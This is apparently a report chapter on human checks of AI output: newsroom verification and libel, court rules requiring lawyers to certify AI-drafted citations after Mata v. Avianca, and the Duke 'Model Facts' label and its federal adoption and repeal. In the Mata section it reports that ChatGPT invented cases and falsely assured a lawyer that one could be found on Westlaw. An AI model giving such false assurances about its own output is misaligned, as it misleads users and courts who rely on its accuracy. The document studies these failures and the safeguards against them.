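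Libel law gives news owners a financial reason to check AI output. A public figure suing in the United States must prove actual malice, meaning a knowing or reckless falsehood. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court said a publisher could hardly claim good faith for a story based wholly on an unverified anonymous phone call, among other examples. A claimant could argue that an unchecked chatbot answer is similar, especially if the newsroom's own policy describes AI output as unvetted. A written rule may therefore increase the legal risk for a newsroom that doesn't follow it.

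Libel covers only false statements that damage someone's reputation, and a reference to a nonexistent novel seldom does that. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation is not knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. Putting a faithful paraphrase in quotation marks would therefore break newsroom rules but probably carry little legal risk.

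### Press freedom and the work that escapes

Journalists have a serious reason to prefer these patchy sanctions to a licence. The government might choose the licensing board, and a board with the power to bar reporters for careless checking could also use it to punish unwelcome reporting. In 1985 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that Costa Rica's compulsory licensing of journalists violated freedom of expression. The court distinguished journalism from law and medicine because everyone has a right to gather and publish information. The same objection would apply to a legal duty to check AI output if officials could decide which newsrooms had checked enough.

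Critics of self-regulation reply that it works through employers, but many journalists now don't have one. A third of American journalists were freelance or self-employed in 2023, according to a Pew study that Noveck cites. A client can drop a careless freelancer, as King Features did, but other clients may never hear why. A freelancer also has no newsroom training and usually no union contract, and may be paid too little per article to spend an afternoon checking it.

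Syndication widens the gap, because one unchecked article can reach many papers whose editors each assume that somebody else has read it. A licence would not necessarily solve this, because a licensed writer can also skip a check. A publisher could instead check everything it prints, including material it buys. For the Sun-Times, that would have meant looking up 15 books, but publishers save money on bought-in pages partly by not editing them.

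## Checks on AI-generated citations in court filings

Journalists answer mainly to their employers for unchecked AI output, but lawyers also answer to the court that receives it. A judge can fine a lawyer who cites an invented case, remove them from the lawsuit or refer them for discipline. Since 2023, American judges have used that authority to make people sign a statement that they have checked their citations, a routine lawyers developed long before AI.

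### Cite-checking before chatbots

Lawyers in countries with English-style legal systems argue from precedent, so much of a brief (a written argument to a court) consists of claims about what earlier courts decided. Cite-checking means confirming those claims before filing. Law firms often give the job to junior lawyers or paralegals.

Before chatbots, people checking citations worried mainly that a later court had overruled a case, and seldom that the case did not exist. Simon Greenleaf, a lawyer in Maine, reportedly relied on an English decision in court and then learned that English judges no longer followed it. He began collecting such cases and published his list in 1821. In 1873 Frank Shepard of Chicago started selling gummed labels that listed later decisions about a case, for lawyers to paste into the margins of their law reports. Lawyers still call checking how later courts treated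 a case "Shepardizing", although they now do it in the databases Lexis and Westlaw, which put a warning symbol on cases that later courts have rejected.

Courts mostly left the method of checking citations to the legal profession and relied on the lawyer's signature. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies in federal trial courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal positions rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule doesn't define what a reasonable inquiry into a citation involves.

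### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight in 2019. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers filed a reply citing several decisions that seemed to help him. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had found them with ChatGPT. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply. LoDuca had read it for style and flow but hadn't looked up the cases.

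Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cited cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, couldn't either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. In April LoDuca filed what looked like the opinions, or parts of them, but six of the decisions were fake. Schwartz had also obtained these texts from ChatGPT. He had asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, and its reply was that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

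On 22 June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single penalty of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge named as an author of the fake opinions. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he criticized the lawyers for standing by the cases after Avianca's warning instead of admitting that they couldn't find them.

### How to check a citation

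One of the fakes was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with the citation 925 F.3d 1339. This means page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, which publishes federal appeals decisions. A full check of a citation like this has five steps:

1. Find the case in a legal database or a printed law report, using the citation as well as the name. Page 1339 of that volume falls in the middle of an unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*, so this step alone would have exposed *Varghese*.
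2. Read the case to see whether it supports the argument. An AI model may cite a real case that decided something else, or even the opposite.
3. Compare each quotation with the original word for word, and make sure that it comes from the court's ruling and not from a dissenting judge.
4. Look up what later courts have said about the case, to confirm that it is still good law.
5. Record who checked each citation.

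The first step takes a minute and catches wholly invented cases. The second takes much longer and needs legal judgement. At ten minutes a case, reading the 30 cases cited in a brief takes five hours, which can use up much of the time AI saved on the draft.

Artigliere's *From Training to Execution* describes how Rose Hunter Jones, a litigator at the firm Hilgers, has junior lawyers handle the last step. When they use AI on a brief, they write a short memo listing the materials they reviewed, the prompts they used and the checks they made. They also certify in the memo that they compared each citation with its source for accuracy and context, and they keep the memo in the same folder as the drafts and sources. Jones discourages string cites, which are lists of several cases supporting the same point, because they give a model more chances to invent something and the supervising lawyer more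 to verify.

The supervising lawyer can't simply delegate citation checking. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) covers a dispute on this point. Firms have long had paralegals check citations, but a paralegal may be better placed to confirm that a case exists than to judge whether it supports the argument.

### One judge's certificate and its copies

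Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Dallas, issued the first well-known court order on AI-drafted filings on 30 May 2023, three weeks before Castel's ruling. He began drafting it at a judicial conference where speakers showed how chatbots make up cases. It was a standing order, a rule that a judge sets for cases in their own courtroom, so Starr needed nobody else's approval.

Starr required lawyers appearing before him to file a certificate attesting either that no generative AI would draft any part of their filings or that a human being would check whatever it drafted, using print law reports or traditional legal databases. Requiring those sources rules out what Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT to confirm its own answer. Starr warned that he would strike filings from anyone who had not supplied the certificate.

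Other judges copied him closely. Yeary (2026), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, quotes a rule from Judge Olvera in southern Texas that offers the same two options and also mentions print reporters. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, in Starr's own district, uses Starr's title, "Mandatory Certification Regarding Generative Artificial Intelligence". Starr's examples of generative AI were ChatGPT, Harvey.AI and Google Bard. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), which Judge Nina Wang put into effect that December, gives the same list with Bard updated to Gemini. The Bankruptcy Appellate Panel of the Tenth Circuit's *In re* (2025), a general order issued that September, still mentions Google Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024.

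Copying let the idea spread quickly, but judges also changed it to suit themselves:

- Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in northern California, told filers to keep records of their prompts.
- Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade wanted lawyers to name the program and the passages it had drafted, and to certify that they had not given it confidential information.
- Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, banned AI from the preparation of filings altogether.
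- José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, required filers to identify which parts AI had generated, as Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports.
- Wang required a signature from every person who had helped to draft the document, whether or not anyone had used AI.

Whole courts also wrote rules. The federal court for eastern Texas extended a rule for people representing themselves to all litigants from December 2025, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence*, a local rule of California's Santa Clara County Superior Court, requires no separate form because filing a document certifies that it is accurate.

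At least one litigant challenged what appears to be Wang's order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors. The litigant argued, among other things, that the order intruded on work product (the material lawyers prepare for a case) and amounted to legislating from the bench. The court found no merit in either argument.

### The Fifth Circuit's abandoned rule

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate for everyone filing there. The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* reproduces the draft. Filers would have certified either that they had not used generative AI in drafting the document, or that a human had checked the accuracy of all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis". Strench (2023) noted that if a filer did not comply,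 the court could strike the document or impose sanctions.

In about six months, the certificate went from one judge's courtroom to a proposed rule for an entire circuit. Lawyers objected that existing rules already covered the problem, and in June 2024 the court dropped the proposal. The court reminded lawyers that they still had to check their filings and that using AI would not excuse a false one.

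### Florida, Connecticut and the Tenth Circuit

The same copying and variation happened in Florida's state courts, where several circuit courts wrote their own orders requiring filers to disclose AI use and certify their citations. The state's Supreme Court called these orders reasonable but complained of "a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations", according to *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026). On 28 May 2026 the court amended Rule 2.515, which covers signatures on court documents.

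Since 15 June, Florida lawyers have had to certify that the authorities they cite exist and that they have cited them accurately. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* that this duty is in paragraph (d)(2) of the rule and covers every legal authority in a filing, not just those that came from AI. Judges may sanction lawyers and people representing themselves who cite bogus cases.

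Connecticut's judges followed the same month. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, lawyers and self-represented filers must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI. Those who don't could lose their case. Including evidence extends the check beyond traditional cite-checking, which covers only the law. Filers can't use a legal database to identify a fake photograph or text message as they can a fake case.

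The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five neighbouring states, had already fined a lawyer $1,000 for citing seven invented cases, according to the Denver Gazette (2026). She had written an argument and then asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support it. The chatbot supplied a plausible case name and an invented argument, and she didn't check the quotations against real cases. Lawyers are supposed to read the cases before deciding what they can argue. A chatbot makes it easy to reverse that order because it will usually supply whatever support the user asks for.

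In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit proposed a rule on AI in filings, and it approved the rule on 20 November after receiving only a few comments. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is the first of its kind in any of the 13 federal appeals courts. As Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, explains, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all the authorities and quotations they cite. Reuters' account, relayed in РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), gives the terms in more detail. A person must confirm that:

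- every cited source exists;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
- the decisions really support the arguments in the filing;
- the document complies with procedural and ethical rules.

The rule allows the use of AI. It forbids filings made for an improper purpose, such as delay, and requires factual claims to be supported by the case record.

The court can impose penalties on its own initiative or at the other side's request. It can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also fine the offender, order them to pay the other side's legal costs and start disciplinary proceedings, which can end with a lawyer losing the right to appear before the court. It can sanction both the lawyer who signed the document and the client. A client who loses an appeal over a fake citation may never have seen the brief,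 so some of these penalties could fall hardest on someone who had no chance to check it.

### Disclosing AI use or certifying accuracy

Some of these rules require filers to disclose whether they used AI, and sometimes where. Others require them to certify that the filing is accurate. Starr's certificate combined the two by having lawyers either state that they had not used AI or promise to check its output. Wang requires both disclosure and certification. Florida's rule and the Tenth Circuit's emphasize accuracy.

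The Mata brief shows why it is better to have lawyers certify that someone checked the citations than that no AI was used. LoDuca said he hadn't known that Schwartz used ChatGPT, so he could have honestly certified that no AI had drafted the brief, and the fake cases would still have reached the judge. He could not have honestly certified that someone had looked up every case, because nobody had.

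Disclosure also becomes less useful as AI becomes more common. Artigliere cites a 2026 industry report in which 69% of legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools for work. If most filings carry a notice that AI helped, the notice does little to help a judge decide which ones to examine. It is also hard to define what counts as AI use. Legal databases now include AI features, and a lawyer who accepts a word processor's suggested sentence may not think of that as using generative AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* lists the difficulty of defining AI and the burden on litigators among the reasons the federal judiciary's own rulemaking has stalled.

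A disclosure rule depends on lawyers being honest about using AI, and they have reasons not to be. The trainee solicitor in Xia's interviews hid AI use from older colleagues, and a lawyer might expect a judge to be no more sympathetic. A notice on the first page could invite suspicion of a carefully checked brief, while a careless lawyer could avoid that suspicion by saying nothing.

Disclosure still helps the judge's staff and the other side know where to start looking, and having to write the notice may remind the filer to check. It would also let researchers count how many filings involve AI, a figure they badly need.

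Courts have taken different approaches. In September 2025 Starr's own district adopted a rule requiring lawyers to disclose any use of generative AI on the first page of a brief. Connecticut's rule covers only AI output, and the Tenth Circuit's is aimed at filings prepared with AI. If only people who used AI must sign a certificate, signing it discloses that use, and the rule again depends on how AI is defined. Florida avoided this by covering all citations. A lawyer there breaks the same rule whether a bad citation comes from an old brief or a chatbot.

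### Whether existing duties were enough

The argument that existing rules are enough, which persuaded the Fifth Circuit, still has defenders. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* calls requirements to label AI use "unnecessary, unworkable, and potentially dangerous". It points out that Castel needed no special AI rule to punish the lawyers in *Mata*, because he could use Rule 11. In November 2023 a disciplinary judge in Colorado likewise suspended a lawyer who had filed a motion with fictitious cases from ChatGPT. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 also based lawyers' duties when using AI on existing rules about competence, honesty and supervision.

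Orders that differ from judge to judge create their own problems. A lawyer with three cases in one courthouse may need a certificate for the first judge, a first-page notice for the second and nothing for the third. Someone who forgets the notice can face sanctions even though every citation in the brief is correct and the mistake harmed nobody. Keeping track of the requirements also takes attention away from the cases.

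Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, accepts part of the objection. He told Reuters that lawyers already had to verify their filings, but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings they had not verified, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). On this view, the new rule is mainly meant to get lawyers to carry out an existing duty.

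Artigliere, a retired judge, borrows the surgeon Atul Gawande's distinction between failing because you don't know enough and failing to use what you know, and puts most AI errors in court in the second group. Lawyers generally know they must verify AI output, but they work to deadlines, and a chatbot's draft looks finished. Artigliere, who used to fly, compares the remedy to a pilot's checklist, which trained people use because memory is unreliable under pressure. A certificate that lists the steps could serve as a similar reminder for a lawyer about to file. Rule 11 is a weaker reminder because it refers only to a reasonable inquiry and most lawyers think about it only when something has gone wrong.

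Those who say "Rule 11 is enough" also overlook a gap in the law. Rule 11 governs federal trial courts, and appeals courts have separate rules. The Tenth Circuit has in effect brought much of Rule 11 into appeals through provisions on improper purpose and factual support that closely resemble it.

The complaint about confusion is a good argument against letting individual judges set their own rules, but not against a single rule for a whole state or circuit. Florida's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion. The objectors seem to be right that punishment doesn't require new rules, since judges have had little trouble finding the power to sanction fake citations. The argument for the newer rules is that they prevent some fakes from being filed, but there is little evidence that they do.

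### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main public list of fake citations, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. An accusation by the other side is not normally enough, though he includes a few decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The Fifth Circuit has cited his work since dropping its rule.

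| Date | Cases on the list |
| --- | --- |
| Late May 2025 | 116 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The April figure comes from Charlotin, the June one from TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the October one from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were American.

These numbers would have surprised people who followed *Mata* at the time. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against making the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive.

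Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford analyzed the database that Willison quotes and found in October 2025 that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. She called it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools had let down so many people who couldn't afford a lawyer. About 90% of the lawyers she studied worked alone or in small firms. Both the lawyers and the people representing themselves were most often using chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

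Cite-checking is a professional habit that someone fighting an eviction alone has never acquired, and the rules need to account for this. Such a person may not know that a real case can no longer be good law, and probably has no subscription to Westlaw. Professional discipline does not apply to them either. A certificate that lists the steps might help them more than it helps lawyers, because it may be the first explanation they have had of what to check. Free sites such as CourtListener and Google Scholar are enough for the first three steps, though not always for the fourth.

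In November 2026 Charlotin reported that the number of cases with hallucinated citations had fallen worldwide that year. Henderson reports that Charlotin attributes the fall to greater awareness of hallucinations and better models. Charlotin did not mention court rules. He sells a reference checker, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play down the problem.

The fall in new decisions is hard to see in the running totals. The list grew by 639 cases between 4 June and 10 October, or about 150 a month, up from an average of roughly 110 a month over the year before. The list can grow faster while new decisions fall, because the total goes up when Charlotin adds a decision, even if the court issued it long before. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they concern, so a drop in new decisions in 2026 may partly reflect what people filed in 2025.

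Even if the fall is real, it is very weak evidence that the rules work. The timing does not fit the most important ones, since Florida's and Connecticut's arrived in the middle of the year and the Tenth Circuit's has not yet taken effect. The fall was also worldwide, while the rules described here are American. Better models would reduce the number of fake cases whether or not a court required a certificate, and so would lawyers taking more care after reading about other people's fines.

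The database can't settle the question, because it counts only fakes that a judge noticed and wrote about, and judges may write about them less as they become routine. It also doesn't show how many filings used AI without a problem. If twice as many filings used AI in 2026 and the number of fakes stayed the same, the database wouldn't show that the risk per filing had halved.

Comparing one judge's courtroom with another's wouldn't help much either. There are roughly 700 seats for federal trial judges, so even if every American case on the list had come before one of them, each judge would have seen an average of about two in more than three years. That is too few to show whether Starr's certificate made any difference. A better test would check every citation in a random sample of briefs from courts with and without a certificate, filed before and after it was introduced. This would be laborious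 but not difficult, because court filings are mostly public and fake cases are easy to identify. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Where the check fails

Individual sanctions cases show more about how the check fails. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the weak point was the signature. Lawyers from out of state often need local counsel, a lawyer admitted in that court who files on their behalf. The brief contained authorities that AI had invented. The local lawyer said he had received it at the last minute, but he took responsibility for the errors. In 2026 the magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two but did not sanction the local lawyer.

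LoDuca had been in much the same position three years earlier, signing for a colleague who could not file the document himself. Both times, the person whose signature was supposed to guarantee the brief had not done the research. A certificate gives local counsel a better reason to refuse to sign, but the client could lose the case if counsel refuses an hour before the deadline. An earlier internal deadline would probably help more, because it would give the signer time to look up the cases.

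A lawyer who has just been caught doesn't necessarily check more carefully the next time. In June 2026 Masnick reported on lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who used inaccurate or fictitious citations in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

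Large firms with written policies have also filed false citations. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 Alabama case, a sophisticated legal team's filings contained false citations from AI. The judge publicly reprimanded the lawyers responsible, removed them from the case and referred them for discipline. Artigliere takes this as evidence that policies and training don't guarantee that anyone will check the citations. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reprimanded a lawyer for briefs "replete with fake and hallucinated citations", according to Mills.

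Some fakes should have been especially easy to catch because they were attributed to the same court that was reading them. West Virginia's Supreme Court of Appeals sets out its main holdings in numbered "syllabus points", which lawyers quote in their filings. Dickerson (2026), in *Justices ask lawyer about ‘significant errors’ in AI filing*, reports that the justices questioned a lawyer about syllabus points that they called fabricated.

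Judges have made the same mistake, and none of these certificates applies to them. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit considered a trial court's order that had blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes and contained AI hallucinations. One appeals judge asked how they could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. The trial judge had explained in October 2025 that a law clerk used an AI tool to draft an order in the case, and that the court issued it before the usual review, which included cite-checking.

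## The "Model Facts" label: from one hospital system to federal rule and repeal

In March 2020 a team at Duke University in North Carolina published a one-page label telling doctors and nurses when to rely on a prediction tool and when not to. It applies at an earlier stage of work than a court certificate, which a lawyer uses to vouch for a finished document. The US government added a much longer version of the label to its rules for health-record software in December 2023. It repealed that version in October 2026, partly because it believed clinicians hardly ever read it.

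### A question about intensive care

The idea for the label came from a discussion of a different tool. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that estimated, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Its developers wanted doctors to involve palliative care earlier and ask high-risk patients sooner how much treatment they wanted. The model had performed well on past patients, at other hospitals and in live use. Someone then asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

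The question sounded harmless, and nobody could immediately say what might go wrong. The team thought of a model for predicting pneumonia deaths that Microsoft researchers had described in 2015. In its data, patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where they got more treatment, so the model rated them as lower risk. A doctor who used it to decide who could safely go home might have sent home some of the patients who most needed to stay in hospital.

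Duke's mortality model could have misled doctors in the same way. A low score meant that similar patients had survived with the care they received, which for some may have included intensive care.

Developers, clinicians and regulatory experts at Duke designed the "Model Facts" label shortly afterwards, copying the structure of the labels on food, drugs and medical devices. A reporting standard for prediction models already existed, but it applied to journal articles. Clinicians often use a model without reading the article about it, so the designers wanted the information to come with the model.

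### The Sepsis Watch label

The first label described Sepsis Watch, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. Duke began using this software in its emergency department in November 2018. It uses data in the health record to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. A nurse on the hospital's rapid response team watches the results and phones the emergency doctor about high-risk patients, and the doctor decides whether to start treatment.

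| Part of the label | What it covered for Sepsis Watch |
| --- | --- |
| Name, locale and version | Which model this was, which hospital the label applied to and when the model last changed |
| Summary and mechanism | The model estimated the chance that an adult in the emergency department would develop sepsis within four hours |
| Validation and performance | How well the model had done on different groups of patients, including Duke's own |
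| Uses and directions | The model picked out patients for a closer look and did not diagnose sepsis |
| Warnings | Do not use it in settings where nobody has evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in intensive care without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically |
| Other information | Links to publications and further details |

Sendak and colleagues point out that publications about machine learning models rarely discuss directions or warnings. The warnings for Sepsis Watch cover settings where its scores might not mean what they did in testing. In intensive care, for instance, most patients are already very ill, so a score that would be unusual in the emergency department may be common.

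The label's performance section gave both the area under the curve (AUC), which researchers usually report, and the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be right. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. The positive predictive value is more useful to clinicians because, unlike the AUC, it takes into account how common the condition is.

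Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 emergency patients develop sepsis, and that a tool catches 36 of them by raising 180 alerts, so one alert in five is right. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the tool might still catch 60% of them and wrongly flag the same share of everyone else. It would then catch six and raise about 152 false alarms. Only one alert in 26 would be right, and a nurse might soon start ignoring the alerts. The AUC could be identical in both places, which is why Sendak and colleagues wanted a new label for every new setting.

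The label is a borderline case of a practitioner-invented safeguard. Its designers worked in the hospital system that would use Sepsis Watch, had clinicians on the team, and made the label for clinicians without any authority asking for it. But the Duke Institute for Health Innovation had developed Sepsis Watch, so the label came from the tool's makers as much as from its users. The Harvard anaesthetists, by contrast, wrote rules for their own daily work.

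Sendak and colleagues wrote that the label was a starting point for other teams to criticise and adapt, and that it needed rigorous testing rather than immediate adoption. They knew that researchers had already tested a similar summary for medicines, the "Drug Facts" box, in several randomised trials. They did not settle where clinicians would find the label, or how it would reach someone who received an alert by text message and didn't realise that a model had produced it.

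### How the label reached a federal rule

Duke published the label under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt or sell it if they credit the source. Software companies and regulators could therefore use the format without negotiating with the university.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, proposed a rule on algorithms in health-record software in April 2023. The department announced the final version on 13 December (HHS, 2023). The rule, whose title begins "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability", is known as HTI-1. According to the Duke institute, it cites the Model Facts label "multiple times".

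The rule had other precursors besides Duke's label. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a professional society for health technology, lists four facts that health record software already had to supply about its decision support: a citation for the evidence, the developer, the source of funding, and the release and revision dates. In 2019, researchers led by Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, had proposed "model cards" for machine learning. Sendak and colleagues cited that work, and "model card" became the common name for the federal requirement.

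HTI-1 changed what record software must do to earn federal certification, but required nothing of hospitals. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but few can do without it because hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. By 2021, 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors had a certified system. The office could therefore reach nearly every hospital doctor in the country with a safeguard by regulating a fairly small number of companies.

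From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a score for the risk of readmission, had to make 31 source attributes available to its users. They covered:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- what it predicts, for which patients, and which uses are out of scope;
- its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from, and whether it uses details such as race or social circumstances;
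- how the developer tested it, including for fairness, and how well it performed;
- how the developer would monitor and update it.

Developers also had to assess and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, a requirement called intervention risk management.

### From one page to 31 attributes

Duke updated its template to match the federal list and describes the change as adding "a few additional fields". The new version, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts*, has about fifty prompts and a performance table with 36 cells. New sections on fairness and on monitoring after installation contain ten prompts between them. In one of the ten, Duke asks for the rule the hospital will use to decide whether to update the model, and elsewhere in the template it asks who carried out external testing. These questions are sensible, but a nurse with a possible case of sepsis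 does not need the answers.

The list grew because it had to serve more readers. Under HTI-1, the attributes were expected to help both health professionals deciding whether to use a tool and organisations deciding whether to install one. An organisation needs to know who funded a model and how the vendor will maintain it. A clinician mainly needs the warnings, which are easier to miss in a longer document.

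The federal rule also let vendors put the information further from where users work. HIMSS explains that a vendor could show the attributes directly, let users click through to them or provide a link. A vendor could therefore comply by providing a link that few users noticed.

Perhaps the most important change was that, under HTI-1, the vendor supplied the facts and described a product for all its customers. Duke's label had described one model in one hospital, and the people who wrote it could look up how the model performed there.

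In 2021, Andrew Wong and a team at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, on about 38,000 hospital stays. Epic's documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic disputed the findings. The lower figure emerged only in local testing, so a card based on Epic's documents would have looked reassuring.

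HTI-1 allowed for this by letting hospitals edit the attributes, so a hospital could add its own results. But the hospital would first have to do the testing, which takes data, statisticians and time that many small hospitals don't have.

In December 2024, shortly before the requirement started, ONC tried to create demand for it. Its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

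### The office's reasons for repeal

Twelve months later the office, then using the name ASTP/ONC, proposed to drop them. The proposal, known as HTI-5, appeared on 29 December 2025 and would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one on decision support. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) gives several reasons for removing the source attributes and the risk management requirement.

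The office's most quoted reason was that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" an attribute. Software developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the cards while caring for patients. The office concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals and professionals.

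This is weaker than it sounds, because the proposal cited a lack of public evidence but gave no figures on how often the cards were used. It did give figures for a different function, which helps doctors merge medication lists from other hospitals. Those came from software companies' own test results, and included 66 million medications that Epic's customers had reconciled. Vendors may well have logs of how often users opened a card, but the office did not cite any.

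The claim about clinicians' time came from an April 2025 letter in which the vendors' trade association suggested ways to deregulate. Vendors are well placed to know whether people use a feature, but they were also paying to maintain this one. Their account is still plausible, because clinicians are busy and even a useful reference document gets few visits once people know what is in it.

The office also found no sign of the benefits it had predicted. In HTI-1 it had estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years in the treatment of sepsis alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models. It now found no published research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated AI, and no public evidence that they had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. But vendors had started supplying the cards only at the beginning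 of 2025, so hospitals had had less than a year to compare products, replace one and publish the results.

Vendors had a better argument when they complained that they had to document their tools, while other technology companies selling similar AI to hospitals did not. A sepsis alert built into the record needed a card, while a general chatbot the same doctor opened in a browser didn't. The office accepted the complaint and acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat similar technologies alike. Unequal coverage could equally justify extending the requirement, but only Congress or other regulators could have done that.

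The change in politics was another reason for repeal, and it would have applied however many clinicians had opened a card. When the office finalised HTI-1, it cited two orders by President Biden, one on racial equity and one on the risks of AI. President Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review actions taken under the AI order and undo any that conflicted with a policy of American dominance in AI. The office noted that it had first proposed the cards six months before Biden's AI order, but conceded that the aims were similar.

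### Hospital committees as the real readers

Most commenters opposed the plan to remove the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the final rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some replied that the office was looking for the wrong readers. They said hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams needed the cards before a tool went live, and could use them afterwards to compare the vendor's promises with what the tool did.

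The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label in a letter dated 27 February, the last day for comments. The comparison suits the argument about committees, since people read a nutrition label when they buy food rather than each time they eat it. A purchasing committee might read a card once, in a document the vendor emailed, and the record software would not show that it had. Its decision would still affect every patient whose data went through the tool.

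The certification rules already provided for a small group to make such choices. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces a requirement that a limited set of users, identified by role, should be able to configure decision support. A night-shift doctor usually can't switch off a sepsis model, so an account of its training data is less useful to them than to the person who can.

Some evidence suggests that committees used the list. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to AI governance for academic medical centres, requires source attributes when a hospital adopts a clinical AI tool. It also reports that HTI-1 had led several major centres to adopt model cards for tools they built themselves. The rule therefore seems to have influenced hospitals' paperwork as well as vendors' products.

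The guide is written for large teaching hospitals, which are the most likely to have an AI committee. Using a form also doesn't prove that the form changed a decision. The best evidence for the commenters' argument would be a hospital that rejected or switched off a tool because of information on its card. The office reported finding no public evidence of this, but hospitals have little reason to publicise such decisions, and a vendor's contract may discourage them from doing so.

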